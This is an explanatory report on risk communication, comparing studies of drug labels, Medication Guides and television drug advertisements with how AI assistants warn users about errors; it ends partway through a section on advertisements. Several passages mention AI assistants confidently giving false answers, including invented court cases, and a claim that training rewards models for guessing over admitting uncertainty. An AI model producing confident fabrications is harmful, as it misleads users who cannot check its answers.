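# Layered and tailored risk information: what medicine-label research suggests for AI assistants

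## How people are told about the risks of medicines and of AI assistants

Risk communication is the study and practice of telling people about hazards in a form they can use. Medicines have been among its main subjects for decades. Nearly every drug that helps can also harm, and patients mostly take drugs at home, with no doctor or pharmacist to ask, so they depend a good deal on written warnings. Researchers have reworded, shortened and reordered those warnings, tailored them to particular readers, and tested how readers interpreted them.

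AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are programs that answer questions in ordinary language. They run on large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous quantities of existing text, and some of what they produce is false. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32% of US adults had used such a tool for health information or advice in the past year. Many of these people lack the medical knowledge to verify an answer. They are a little like patients with a new prescription, in that somebody else knows the product's faults better and has to explain them in writing.

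The comparison between medicines and AI assistants has limits. A drug label describes a fixed product, and many of its side effects have been counted in trials and later reports. An assistant answers questions on subjects as different as tax forms and rashes, and its developer cannot list in advance which answers will be wrong.

### The papers that come with a medicine

A US patient who collects a prescription may go home with several texts by different writers. The shortest is on a small coloured sticker that the pharmacy puts on the bottle, with a single instruction such as "Take with food". The wording usually comes from the pharmacy's software or a label supplier, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not approve it.

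A Medication Guide is a patient leaflet that FDA requires with certain prescription drugs. According to FDA's *Patient Labeling Resources*, a guide is required when it could help prevent serious adverse reactions, when the drug has serious risks that might change a patient's decision to take it, or when how well the drug works depends heavily on patients following the directions. The drug company writes the guide, FDA approves it, and the pharmacy must provide it on paper unless the patient asks for an electronic copy. Many pharmacies add their own leaflet, called consumer medication information, which neither FDA nor the drug company reviews.

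Patients often receive several overlapping paper documents about a medicine, which they find confusing, according to Bapat, Patel and Sansgiry (2017) in *Role of Information Anxiety and Information Load*. In February 2009, an advisory committee urged FDA to replace these with a single standard document. In May 2023, the agency proposed a one-page document called Patient Medication Information.

Nonprescription drugs carry their warnings on the package, in a panel headed "Drug Facts". FDA sets the order of the headings and much of the wording, and the manufacturer fills in the panel. For many long-established ingredients, FDA publishes standard wording, and a product that follows it needs no individual approval. For other products, FDA approves each label. The language is deliberately plain, with "uses" replacing the older term "indications".

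FDA controls advertisements less tightly. The company that sells a prescription drug writes the advertisements for it, including the statement of the main risks that a television advertisement must contain. FDA regulates this promotion, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, but it does not normally approve an advertisement before it runs.

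The European Union relies on a leaflet inside the package, and *Patient information leaflets* (Herber, Gies and colleagues, 2014) describes how it is written, approved and tested. The manufacturer writes the leaflet to a standard template, and EU law requires language that lay people can understand. The regulator that licenses the medicine approves the text. Since November 2005, makers of newly authorised medicines have also had to test the leaflet on readers. A leaflet usually passes if nine in ten readers can find a given piece of information and nine in ten of those can show they understand it.

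### Where an assistant's user meets a warning

No regulator approves the wording of risk information about a general-purpose assistant the way FDA approves a Medication Guide. The developer decides what to say and where to put it, and users may find it on the screen, inside an answer or in a separate technical document.

The standing disclaimer is a fixed notice that the product shows whatever the user asks. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a page of design guidance, includes a January 2025 screenshot with the notice "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it". BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini* describes the same line as a persistent footnote to conversations. Google's *Use Gemini Apps* uses similar wording, "Gemini Apps can make mistakes", and adds that users should not rely on the responses for professional advice. Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways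 with AI Overviews* gives the wording for AI summaries in its search results as "AI responses may include mistakes".

Developers say more on their help pages. Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* states that Claude "can occasionally produce responses that are incorrect or misleading" and tells users to scrutinise high-stakes advice. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* is more specific, listing fabricated quotes, studies and citations among possible errors and warning that the model may express "high confidence even in incorrect answers". But users have to look for these pages, whereas pharmacies hand out written information with medicines.

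An in-answer hedge is an expression of doubt or limitation within a particular answer, for instance "I'm not certain of this dose, so check it with a pharmacist." No employee writes that sentence. The model generates it, and the developer can only influence, through training, when such sentences appear. A hedge can therefore follow the question, turning up beside a doubtful dose and staying away from the boiling point of water, which a fixed notice cannot do. It can also be missing exactly where a reader needs it. In OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company's researchers argue that standard training and testing reward a model for guessing over admitting uncertainty. ("Hallucinations" are confident answers that are not true.)

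Finally, developers report tests of a model's abilities, limits and risks in a system card, a long technical document that can run to more than a hundred pages. They also use model cards, an earlier and shorter form, to state what a model is for and where it falls short. Zhou and colleagues cite a finding that only 17.4% of model cards on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, had anything in the section on bias, risks and limitations.

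System cards are more detailed, but mostly specialists read them. The closest equivalent in medicine is probably the prescribing information, the dense document that the FDA approves for doctors and pharmacists. Patients can read it too, but few do. Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency* that different groups need different explanations. Too much disclosure can also overload readers and lower their trust.

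### From notice to action

A warning on a bottle or a screen works only if the reader notices it, understands it, remembers it at the right moment, believes that it is relevant and acts on it. Doxycycline, a common antibiotic, makes some people's skin burn unusually fast in the sun, and its sticker might read "Avoid prolonged exposure to sunlight."

A patient who moves the tablets into a weekly pill box may never see the sticker warning against prolonged sun exposure. Another may see it but think it means the bottle should be kept out of the sun, or not know whether "prolonged" means twenty minutes or a whole day. Plain wording helps here because it says what to do. A third may understand the warning but forget it by the time they are at the beach, without the bottle to remind them. Someone who never burns may remember it but assume it applies only to people with paler skin. A roofer may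 believe the warning and still work in the sun because the job requires it.

Patients can also act on a warning in the wrong way, by giving up the antibiotic and leaving the infection half treated. Herber and colleagues held six focus groups with 35 German patients who took tablets for type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure or high cholesterol. In five of the groups, participants described stopping a medicine after reading the leaflet. Other participants had given up reading leaflets or had thrown them out. One participant, whose wife was too anxious to take her tablets, had told her to throw the leaflet away and take them.

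Focus groups cannot measure how common such reactions are, and the patients' own doctors chose who took part. Some of the patients' medicines may also have been too old to be covered by the rule on testing leaflets with readers. But a leaflet that passes a readability test may still frighten people who understand it.

Telling people how to respond seems to help at the last step. Zhou and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 127 papers in which frightening messages worked better when they came with advice on dealing with the danger. Examples of such advice are "Wear long sleeves and sunscreen" and, to a lesser extent, "Double-check it", which leaves the user to work out how.

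An assistant's disclaimer has to get through the same steps. In 2023 a US lawyer filed a court document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. At the time, every page of ChatGPT carried the warning "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts", which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) recorded and called clearly inadequate. The lawyer told the court he had not realised that the program could make up cases. Someone can read that warning, take it to mean that ChatGPT occasionally gets a date wrong, and not expect it to invent a complete and convincing judgment.

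Awareness that generative AI makes mistakes has since become widespread. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 US adults that Google and the Ad Council Research Institute ran in May 2025. About 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes. Among the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking its output, 75% said they checked at least some of the time and 24% said they did so rarely or never. People tend to overstate habits like this in surveys, so the true rate of checking may be lower.

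Some respondents saw no need to check results because they believed the tool could draw on the whole internet. Others checked at first but stopped as their trust grew, much as a patient who spends one sunny afternoon without burning may stop wearing a hat. About 11% checked when a result looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew, which would not catch errors that looked right.

Another difficulty is habituation, the fading of attention to a warning that people see again and again. A patient has little time to stop noticing a sticker on a ten-day course of antibiotics, but someone who uses an AI assistant may see the same line under every conversation for months or years. Only experiments can show whether such a line does any good.

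### What a study can measure

Since a warning can fail at several points, two studies of the same text may reach opposite verdicts because they looked at different points.

Comprehension means that readers can correctly explain a text while it is in front of them, as when a researcher shows patients the doxycycline sticker and asks what it means. Recall means that they can state the information later, without the text. Application means that they can use the information to decide correctly in a described situation, which a patient could fail to do even after reciting the sticker word for word. For example, a researcher might ask what Ana should do if she is taking doxycycline and has an outdoor football match on Saturday afternoon.

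Behaviour is the hardest outcome to study because researchers have to find out what patients do at home, so many ask people what they intend to do instead. Bapat and colleagues, for example, showed 360 university students in Houston an ordinary pharmacy leaflet, a one-page leaflet of plain text and a one-page design with symbols and a boxed warning. The students said they were most likely to read the design with symbols. This finding concerns willingness to read among students imagining an illness, and it does not show what real patients would have understood or done.

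Average scores can also mislead, because a warning may score well overall while readers with low health literacy get nothing from it. Health literacy is a person's measured ability to read and use health information.

With assistants, the most important behaviour is appropriate reliance, which means accepting the assistant's correct answers and rejecting or checking its wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues stress that this differs from trust, which is an attitude. Suppose an assistant gets 90 of 100 questions right. A user who accepts every answer accepts ten errors. If a warning scares a second user into rejecting every answer, that user avoids the ten errors but loses 90 correct answers. The second user would report much lower trust on a questionnaire, and a researcher who wanted the warning to reduce trust would count it a success, even though neither user can tell the correct answers from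 the wrong ones.

### Layering, reduction and tailoring

Designers can layer, reduce or tailor a warning, and the results can look alike because each may leave less text at the top of the page. Layering puts a short version first and fuller detail on a later page or behind a link or click. Reduction removes words or whole risks altogether. Tailoring changes the content or presentation to suit one reader or a group of readers. Here is a short warning about doxycycline, changed in each way.

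| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Doxycycline can make your skin burn easily in the sun. It can irritate your gullet, so swallow it with a full glass of water. Rarely, it raises the pressure around the brain, which causes bad headaches and blurred vision. |
| Layered | Front: Doxycycline can make your skin burn easily in the sun. Two more risks are overleaf. Back: the other two sentences, unchanged. |
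| Reduced | Doxycycline can make your skin burn easily in the sun. Swallow it with a full glass of water. |
| Tailored to a patient who takes isotretinoin for acne | Talk to your doctor before taking doxycycline with isotretinoin. Both can raise the pressure around the brain, which causes bad headaches and blurred vision. The sunburn and gullet warnings follow. |

The layered version keeps the rare headache warning for readers who turn the page, the reduced version drops it, and the tailored version puts it first for the patient on isotretinoin, to whom it matters a great deal. Most participants in Herber and colleagues' groups wanted leaflets to keep only the side effects that affect at least one user in a hundred, and one called the rarer ones "merely upsetting". That wish is understandable, but granting it would remove the headache warning for everyone, including the patient on isotretinoin.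 Tailoring avoids this only if whoever produces the warning knows what else the patient takes.

AI companies already layer, tailor and reduce their risk information, even if they don't use those terms. Google supplements Gemini's one-line notice with a fuller page, *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*, which explains among other things that Gemini can misrepresent how it works. OpenAI's *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly* is tailored to parents and teenagers, and explains that errors are more likely when a question is ambiguous or the details are very specific. Reduction is harder to spot because companies don't publish the sentences they remove, but the notice in ChatGPT seems to be an example. In 2023 it mentioned possible errors about people, places and facts. Zhou and colleagues give "AI can make mistakes" as the kind of line that ChatGPT and Gemini use now, which is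 shorter and no longer tells users what sort of thing may be wrong.

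## Rewording pharmacy stickers and shortening the Medication Guide

A pharmacy sticker has room for only one message, so it should be the easiest medicine warning to understand. *Low Literacy Impairs Comprehension of Prescription Drug Warning Labels* (Davis, Wolf and colleagues, 2006) reports a July 2003 test of eight common stickers on 251 adults waiting for appointments at a public hospital clinic in Shreveport, Louisiana. The researchers showed each patient actual-size colour copies and asked, "What does this label mean to you?" They also gave patients a quick word-recognition test that estimates reading level by school grade. The table gives the percentage of patients at each reading level who explained a sticker correctly.

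| Sticker (some wording shortened) | Sixth grade or below | Seventh to eighth grade | Ninth grade or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take with food | 78.4 | 85.9 | 85.9 |
| Do not chew or crush, swallow whole | 46.0 | 84.6 | 77.8 |
| Take with plenty of water | 36.5 | 73.1 | 65.7 |
| Do not drink alcohol with this medication | 41.9 | 65.4 | 59.6 |
| For external use only | 8.1 | 64.1 | 77.8 |
| Avoid prolonged or excessive exposure to sunlight | 4.1 | 35.9 | 35.4 |
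| Refrigerate, shake well, discard after (date) | 8.1 | 18.0 | 22.2 |
| No dairy products, antacids or iron within 1 hour | 0.0 | 6.4 | 14.1 |

Most patients at every reading level understood "Take with food". About two-thirds of the best readers and nearly all of the weakest failed to explain the sunlight warning, the kind that comes with doxycycline. Patients who read at a seventh- or eighth-grade level did roughly as well as those above them, but the three in ten who read at a sixth-grade level or below did much worse.

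Davis and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it covered everything on the sticker, so a patient who mentioned the fridge but forgot the shaking scored nothing. The figures for the longer stickers therefore probably understate how much patients understood. But some mistakes were more serious than omissions. One patient took "Do not chew or crush, swallow whole" to mean "Chew pill and crush before swallowing", and crushing some slow-release tablets can release the whole dose at once.

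Davis and colleagues rated each sticker with a formula based on sentence length and how common the words are. "For external use only" scored at first-grade level or easier, but only 8% of the weakest readers could explain it. The researchers suggest that the phrase is unfamiliar and names no action. "Rub this on your skin. Do not swallow it" would be longer and probably clearer. The formula did predict mistakes across the eight stickers as a group, but the two it rated hardest also included several conditions, so the study can't separate the effect of difficult words from the effect of having several things to remember.

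### Plain words and pictures

Researchers later tested rewritten stickers with 500 adult patients at four clinics in Chicago and Shreveport. Each patient saw nine warnings in one of three versions: the standard stickers, plain language, or plain language with icons that patients had helped to develop. A panel then judged the patients' explanations of the warnings without knowing which version each patient had seen.

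Patients correctly interpreted 80.3% of the standard warnings, 90.6% of the plain-language warnings and 92.1% of the plain-language warnings with icons. Plain language cut errors by about half, from roughly 20 in 100 to 9 in 100. Adding icons improved the result by only 1.5 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

The icons seem to have helped weaker readers more. Among patients with low literacy, the odds of a correct answer were 3.22 times as high with icons as with plain language alone, and among those with marginal literacy they were 2.59 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If patients with low literacy understood 80 in 100 plain-language warnings, which is odds of 4 to 1, adding icons would raise the odds to about 13 to 1, or 93 in 100. But the 95% confidence interval for the 3.22 estimate is wide, from 1.39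 to 7.50, so in this example the true figure could be anywhere from 85 to 97 in 100.

If icons helped weak readers this much and made little difference overall, strong readers presumably gained nothing from them.

In *The effect of illustrations on patient comprehension of medication instruction labels*, Hwang, Tram and Knarr (2005) tested whether adding pictures to stickers, without changing the words, helped patients understand them. They showed 130 patients at three Toronto clinics five stickers as text only, then the same five with the small illustrations that pharmacies were already using. Everyone understood the three simple stickers both times, so the pictures could not have improved comprehension of those. For the two complicated stickers, which covered drowsiness and taking tablets on an empty stomach, 34% and 55% of patients respectively gave a complete answer from the text alone,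 and adding the pictures changed neither figure.

That average doesn't show how individual patients changed. On the drowsiness sticker, 6 patients improved and 11 got worse, and on the empty-stomach sticker, 9 improved and 9 got worse. Most of those who got worse had looked only at the picture. For example, they answered "drowsiness" without also mentioning alcohol and driving. A picture can evidently distract patients from the sentence it is supposed to support.

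The Toronto result contradicts the American one less than it first appears to. Only 6 of the 130 Toronto patients read at sixth-grade level or below, and another 29 at seventh- or eighth-grade level. Hwang and colleagues therefore had fairly few of the readers who benefited in the American trial, and almost none of those who seemed to benefit most. They also tested stock illustrations, whereas the American icons came out of work with patients. One of the stock illustrations was an outline of a stomach, which means little to someone who doesn't know what a stomach looks like.

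*Effect of pharmaceutical pictograms on the textual comprehension of Prescription Medication Leaflets* (2025) reports a Spanish trial that randomly assigned 590 secondary-school students to read leaflets for ibuprofen, omeprazole and an antibiotic, with or without a standard set of American pictograms. The pictograms improved comprehension of all three leaflets, but students with higher health literacy gained the most, which suggests that well-made icons may not always be most helpful to people who read poorly. Perhaps a reader has to understand some of a long leaflet before a picture can help with the rest, whereas an icon on a sticker can convey most of the message. None of the experiments in this report tested that explanation.

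The evidence for plain wording is more consistent. Maghroudi, van Hooijdonk and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28 studies of drug label instructions in *The impact of textual elements on the comprehensibility of drug label instructions*. Patients understood more when a label gave explicit times of day, used everyday words, wrote numbers as numerals and was in their own language. They understood less when one line contained several steps, or when the label used abbreviations or medical jargon. But none of the studies tested how well any single change worked for people with different levels of health literacy, so a pharmacist who wants to help weak readers has good reason to use plain language but can't tell which part of it helps most.

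### Redesigning the Medication Guide

A Medication Guide has the opposite problem from a sticker, because it has room for nearly everything. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an examination of 185 guides, which averaged 1,923 words and had a reading level of around tenth to eleventh grade. The examiners rated only one as suitable. When 449 patients answered questions about the content of these guides, they got 52.7% right on average, and patients with low literacy scored 23.7 points lower. Patients had no time limit and could look at the guide throughout (Wilson, King and Lambert, 2012), so forgetting cannot explain the low scores.

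*Comparative effectiveness of patient-centered strategies to improve FDA medication guides* (2014) describes an attempt to improve the guides. Researchers took three typical guides, rearranged them in several ways and kept the three designs that patients liked most. One put the content into two columns, and another copied the Drug Facts panel on nonprescription medicines. The third used a simple table and followed established advice on writing for people with low health literacy. They then ran a randomised trial with 1,003 adults at two Chicago clinics.

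Patients understood all three new designs better than the standard guide. They scored highest with the simple table, about 4.4 points above the Drug Facts design and 4.0 points above the columns. Patients with low literacy still scored about 32 points below those with adequate literacy.

That last figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that estimates how much each factor shifts a score while the others stay the same. The coefficient for low literacy was −31.92, with a 95% confidence interval from −35.72 to −28.12. The scale is very probably 0 to 100, as in the earlier open-book test. So if a patient with adequate literacy scored 75 with the simple table, the model would predict about 43 for an otherwise similar patient with low literacy. Giving that second patient the Drug Facts design instead would lower the prediction to about 39.

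The choice among three sensible layouts changed scores by about an eighth of the gap between weak and adequate readers. The gain over the old guide may have been larger than 4 points, because the 4-point differences compare the new designs with each other. The coefficient doesn't show that the new designs hurt weak readers, and the researchers report that the table narrowed some of the differences by age and literacy. Reading ability alone may not explain the whole gap, since people with low literacy may also have less practice with tests and less background knowledge of medicine. The researchers concluded that informing all patients would probably take "more aggressive strategies" than redesign.

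### Understanding a page and using it

FDA also wanted to know whether a single page could replace a long guide. Researchers at FDA and RTI International, a research institute, tested this between November 2012 and January 2013. They wrote five handouts for a fictional injectable drug called Rheutopia. One was four pages long and modelled on the Medication Guides of 2009. The other four were one page each and used two layouts, each with and without some extra explanation. The "Bubbles" layout arranged the text in rounded boxes in two columns, and the "over-the-counter" layout resembled a Drug Facts panel.

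The 1,397 participants had rheumatoid arthritis or one of two related conditions, so they might really take such a drug. The researchers randomly assigned which handout each participant received and whether it came online or on paper by post. *The Role of Health Literacy in FDA's New Patient Medication Information* (Boudewyns, McCormack and colleagues, 2013) presented the first results, and *Influence of patient medication information format on comprehension and application* (2015) reported the full analysis.

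Participants understood both one-page layouts better than the four-page guide, and neither layout was clearly better. But people who read a one-page version were no better at applying the information.

A comprehension question might ask whether people who take Rheutopia can develop dry skin, according to the handout. A reader can answer it just by finding "dry skin" on the page. An application question asked what Jack should do after missing a dose. The reader has to find the rule about missed doses, see that it applies to Jack and work out what he should do.

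Patients at home face questions much more like Jack's than like a test of which side effects a handout mentions. Someone with a fever at two in the morning has to decide whether it is the kind described in the handout, and whether to ring a doctor now or wait. If a redesign raises only comprehension scores, a regulator could approve it and the drug company could report a success, even though patients make the same decisions as before.

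The result may partly reflect the test, which may have been too short to detect a modest improvement. *Effects of additional context information in prescription drug information sheets on comprehension* (Kelly, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2022), a later analysis of the same experiment, describes an application score based on only three questions, though Boudewyns and colleagues had listed five. The later analysis compared only the one-page handouts and found that Bubbles readers scored slightly higher on application than readers of the over-the-counter layout, by 0.13 standard deviations. Layout may therefore affect application, but only slightly.

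Participants who scored well on comprehension also tended to score well on application, with correlations of about 0.5. This doesn't show that raising comprehension will raise application. Careful readers with a good education will do well on both kinds of question whatever the handout looks like, so the two scores can be correlated across people even if a better handout improves only one of them.

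People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Most felt confident they could understand the handout, but the correlation between confidence and measured comprehension was below 0.3. A developer or drug company that asks readers whether a warning is clear will learn little about whether they understood it.

The experiment is weaker evidence about people with low health literacy. The researchers measured health literacy by asking participants how easy they found medical instructions, and most rated themselves near the top of the scale, which Boudewyns and colleagues list as a limitation. The 2015 analysis reports that patients' characteristics did not change the format's effect, but it could have missed a real difference because so few participants reported difficulty with medical instructions.

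Evidence on what happens after patients go home is scarcer still. Yang and colleagues reviewed 27 studies of patient information that regulators had required or endorsed, and none directly showed fewer medication errors, harmful drug reactions or hospital admissions. In one encouraging trial of prescription bottle labels, *A Patient-Centered Prescription Drug Label to Promote Appropriate Medication Use and Adherence*, Wolf, Davis and Curtis (2016) found that a redesigned label improved both comprehension and adherence among patients with limited literacy and complicated regimens. This result may not extend to lists of side effects, which, unlike dosing instructions, leave patients to work out what to do.

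### When more explanation leads to less understanding

Telling people the reason for a warning might help them use it. The plain version of the Rheutopia handouts listed symptoms for which patients should call a doctor right away: chills, swollen lymph nodes, night sweats, fever or weight loss. The fuller version added the reason, "You may have a higher chance of getting lymph node cancer," but gave no figures for this risk.

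Kelly and colleagues excluded the four-page guide and, among the 1,119 people who had seen a one-page handout, compared those whose handout included these sentences with those whose handout did not. The extra text lowered comprehension of side effects but made no significant difference to comprehension of the drug's uses or warnings, or to how well people applied the information.

The harm from the extra sentences depended on the layout and on whether the handout came by post or online. Kelly and colleagues report that side-effect comprehension fell by 0.54 standard deviations among readers who had the over-the-counter layout on paper. If scores follow a bell curve, that would take a typical reader from the middle of the group to about the 29th percentile. In their model, the Bubbles layout offsets 0.36 of the drop and online delivery offsets 0.32. The estimated effect is therefore a drop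 of 0.18 for Bubbles on paper, a drop of 0.22 for the over-the-counter layout online, and a gain of 0.14 for Bubbles online.

| Layout | On paper by post | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Over-the-counter | −0.54 | −0.22 |
| Bubbles | −0.18 | +0.14 |

Each of these estimates is uncertain, and the small positive figure may well be noise. Kelly and colleagues conclude only that the extra text reduced comprehension in the over-the-counter layout and on paper, and had no clear effect in Bubbles or online. They suggest the separate boxes may have made the extra sentences easier to take in, but they have no firm explanation for the difference between paper and screen.

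"Less is more" would overstate this finding, because the researchers added a few sentences of one kind and describe some of this material as rather tangential. Their comprehension questions tested whether readers could pick out side effects, uses and warnings. They don't report asking whether readers understood why night sweats mattered, which the extra sentences were meant to explain. A patient who knows that night sweats can be a sign of cancer might ring the doctor sooner, even after forgetting that dry skin was on the list, but the experiment did not measure this.

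### Fewer words, plainer words or a better layout

Most of the redesigns changed several things at once. When researchers replaced a four-page Medication Guide with a one-page handout, they cut its length and changed its layout and probably some of its wording. The higher comprehension scores reflect all of these changes together, so the comparison doesn't show whether a four-page guide with better headings would have done just as well.

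Andrews, Kees and colleagues (2015), in *Factors to Consider in Improving Prescription Drug Pharmacy Leaflets*, came closer to separating these. They also used Rheutopia, in an online experiment with 807 US adults who had arthritis or chronic joint symptoms. Participants saw one of four leaflets and answered seven multiple-choice questions. The baseline leaflet used a Drug Facts layout. The second kept that layout but used simpler words, the third put the same information into two columns of bubbles, and the fourth expanded it into the questions and answers of a Medication Guide. The table gives average scores out of seven.

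| Leaflet | Everyone | Lower health literacy | Higher health literacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Facts layout | 5.44 | 5.02 | 5.60 |
| Same layout, simpler words | 5.26 | 4.21 | 5.66 |
| Same information in bubbles | 5.42 | 4.52 | 5.74 |
| Longer guide | 5.18 | 4.51 | 5.53 |

Across the whole sample, scores for the best and worst leaflets differed by only about a quarter of one question, which could be due to chance. Surprisingly, people with lower health literacy (middle column) did worst with the simpler words. Andrews and colleagues partly attributed this to the leaflet's lack of complexity. Their questions may also have happened to suit the fuller wording.

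This was a weak test of plain language. The original scored at grade 6.8 on a standard readability formula and the simplified leaflet at 6.6, so the rewriting barely changed the difficulty. The researchers defined "lower health literacy" by splitting an online sample at the median. The lower group still averaged 30.8 on a scale where the higher group averaged 35, so few of its members would have resembled the weakest readers in Shreveport.

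The 500-patient sticker trial, in which errors fell by half, therefore remains the best evidence for plainer words. Stickers are already short, so length can't explain much of the drop in errors. The rewording may also have made the instructions more specific, which is arguably part of plain language.

Comparing the versions with and without the extra explanation best isolates the effect of using fewer words, because Kelly and colleagues kept the layout the same. The comparison shows that a few more sentences can reduce comprehension of the text around them, and that a layout with clear divisions may prevent this. It doesn't show what happens when a writer cuts whole risks from a list instead of cutting explanation.

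Layout seems to matter mainly because it helps people find things. Yang and colleagues describe tests of three leaflets that complied with European Union rules. Readers found only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. In *How to Test Mandatory Text Templates*, Pander Maat, Lentz and Raynor (2015) compared the EU's compulsory headings with a structure of their own. Yang and colleagues report that the 128 participants found information more easily with the new structure. It changed the grouping, order and wording of the headings together, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one change. Once a page is reasonably well organised, the choice between columns, boxes and bubbles appears to matter much less.

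Andrews and colleagues took the leaflet away from half of their participants before asking the questions. Overall, people scored 5.50 with the leaflet in view and 5.16 from memory. Those with lower health literacy gained most from keeping it, scoring 4.94 with it and 4.23 without. With the longer guide, however, scores were almost the same either way (5.06 and 5.00), perhaps because people couldn't find the answers in it or didn't try.

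None of these researchers ran a trial that could separate the effects of length, wording and layout. Such a trial could test long and short versions of the same guide, each written in both ordinary and plain language and printed in two layouts. Comparing all eight leaflets properly would require a large number of patients with low literacy.

### The one-page proposal

In May 2023, FDA proposed a rule that would replace Medication Guides with a single page, called Patient Medication Information, for nearly all prescription drugs that patients use at home. FDA's *Medication Guide*, a summary of the proposal with an example page for a drug called Rheutopia, lists the page's four headings: the drug's name, important safety information, common side effects and directions for use. Paper would remain the default, and FDA would keep every page in a free online repository.

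FDA cites research showing that readers understood one page better than four. The agency also expects that clear information may reduce preventable drug reactions and improve patients' health, but there is much less evidence for this, and its own experiment found no improvement in how well readers applied the information.

FDA would ban icons and pictograms from the page to avoid misinterpretation. Some Toronto patients looked at the picture and skipped the sentence, which is a good argument for the ban. But it would also exclude icons developed with patients, which seemed to help weak readers in the sticker trial. The page is supposed to work for people with low literacy, and few other devices have any evidence of helping them. A rule that allowed icons only after testing them on such readers would have fitted the evidence better.

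FDA had not yet decided whether companies should have to test the pages. The trade publisher Citeline reports in *One-Page Patient Medication Information Document Moves Forward Under Proposed Rule* that FDA asked for comments on the value of consumer testing. It adds that FDA did not intend the page to be comprehensive and that some products might need more than one. European manufacturers already have to test their leaflets on readers. Yang and colleagues think the evidence favours FDA's one-page approach, provided the agency adds objective testing and checks that pharmacies deliver the page.

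The proposal has moved slowly. FDA had received more than 57,000 comments when the comment period closed in November 2023, and it planned to phase the pages in over five years after a final rule. FDA had also proposed compulsory patient labelling in 1980, but the incoming Reagan administration withdrew that proposal, according to Citeline's *US Patient Medical Information Rule*.

In September 2025, the US Department of Health and Human Services listed the new rule under "long-term actions", a heading for rules on which an agency doesn't expect to act within a year. But the same entry in HHS's *Regulatory Agenda* (2025) gave July 2026 as the date for a final rule. That date seems to have passed without one, since Yang and colleagues still called the rule "proposed" in October 2026. FDA still uses the old system. According to PolicyRisk's *Drug Warning Labels* (2026), it invited comments in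 January 2026 on the paperwork for existing Medication Guides, which it expected to take a drug company about 320 hours per guide.

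## Cutting the list of risks in television drug advertisements

FDA's one-page leaflet would leave out some of a drug's risks, as television advertisements have done for nearly thirty years. A US advertisement for a prescription drug must state the drug's major side effects and contraindications (conditions or other medicines that make the drug unsafe for someone). FDA calls this the major statement, and in television advertisements a narrator reads it aloud.

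The regulations also call for a "brief summary", as the US broadcasters' association NAB noted in a 2017 comment to FDA. This summary covers every side effect and contraindication in the drug's approved labelling, so reading it aloud could take far longer than a normal commercial. A company can skip it on air by making "adequate provision" for viewers to find the full information elsewhere. FDA has accepted a toll-free number or a website for this purpose since 1997, according to *FDA's Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again* (Zywicki, 2026).

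Adequate provision is layered disclosure written into law. The advertisement gives the major risks, and the rest are available elsewhere. Reading the rest takes more effort than turning to the second page of a leaflet, because people have to go to another medium after the commercial ends. Gemini's one-line notice and supplementary help page have a similar structure, but no regulation specifies what the notice must contain.

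### Keeping only the serious and actionable risks

The major statement can itself be long. Mezher (2017), in *FDA Weighs Limited Risk Info in DTC Ads*, describes a concern that viewers may not understand such a list or may play down the risks in it. ("DTC" stands for direct-to-consumer.)

Researchers at FDA and RTI International therefore tested a shorter statement in *Serious and actionable risks, plus disclosure* (Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues, 2018). They recruited 1,500 US adults for an online experiment: 500 who said they had depression, 500 with insomnia and 500 with high cholesterol. Each person watched a television advertisement for a real drug for their condition.

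The advertisement contained either the original risk statement or one limited to "serious and actionable" risks. Patients can do something about an actionable risk, for instance by telling the doctor about a liver problem before starting the drug. Half the versions also included a line saying that the advertisement did not present every risk. The researchers tested four versions, covering every combination, so they could estimate the effect of each change separately.

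*FDA Officials Study Alternative Approach to Presenting Risk Info in TV Drug Ads* (Mezher, 2017) gives the number of risks in each statement and the main results. The last two columns of the table show how well people remembered the serious and actionable risks, and "recognition" means identifying those risks when prompted.

| Group | Drug | Risks in original | Risks in short version | Recall with short version | Recognition with short version |
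|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Abilify | 17 | 8 | Better | Better |
| Insomnia | Lunesta | 11 | 6 | Better | Better |
| High cholesterol | Crestor | 6 | 4 | Better | No clear difference |

The comparison was fair because both versions contained the most important risks. People who saw the short statement remembered more of those risks, and those in the depression and insomnia groups also recognised more of the drug's benefits. The results were weakest for Crestor, whose list was cut by only two risks. Perhaps shortening an already short list helps little, although three drugs are too few to establish that.

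The short statement had less consistent effects on what people thought of the drug. It changed how severe the risks seemed only in the depression group, and how large the benefit seemed only in the cholesterol group.

The line about missing risks did not impair people's memory of the rest. Recognition of the line itself ranged from 63% to 70%, after correction for bias in people's answers. So perhaps a third of viewers did not register that the list was incomplete, and the researchers did not check whether the others looked up the missing risks. Betts and colleagues concluded that a limited list with such a line "may be an effective strategy".

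FDA asked for public comment on the idea in an August 2017 notice, *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement*. Industry and pharmacy groups generally supported shorter lists, while other respondents called both the plan and the research behind it flawed, according to *Stakeholders Weigh FDA Proposal to Limit Risk Info in DTC Advertisements* (Brennan, 2017). FDA (2023) later tightened the rules by requiring companies to present the major statement in a clear, conspicuous and neutral manner, but it did not change what the statement must contain.

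### How dry mouth can make a drug look safer

A long list may affect more than what people remember. *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements* (Sivanathan and Kakkar, 2017) reports six experiments with 3,059 people in the United States. The experiments compared lists of major side effects with the same lists plus a few minor ones.

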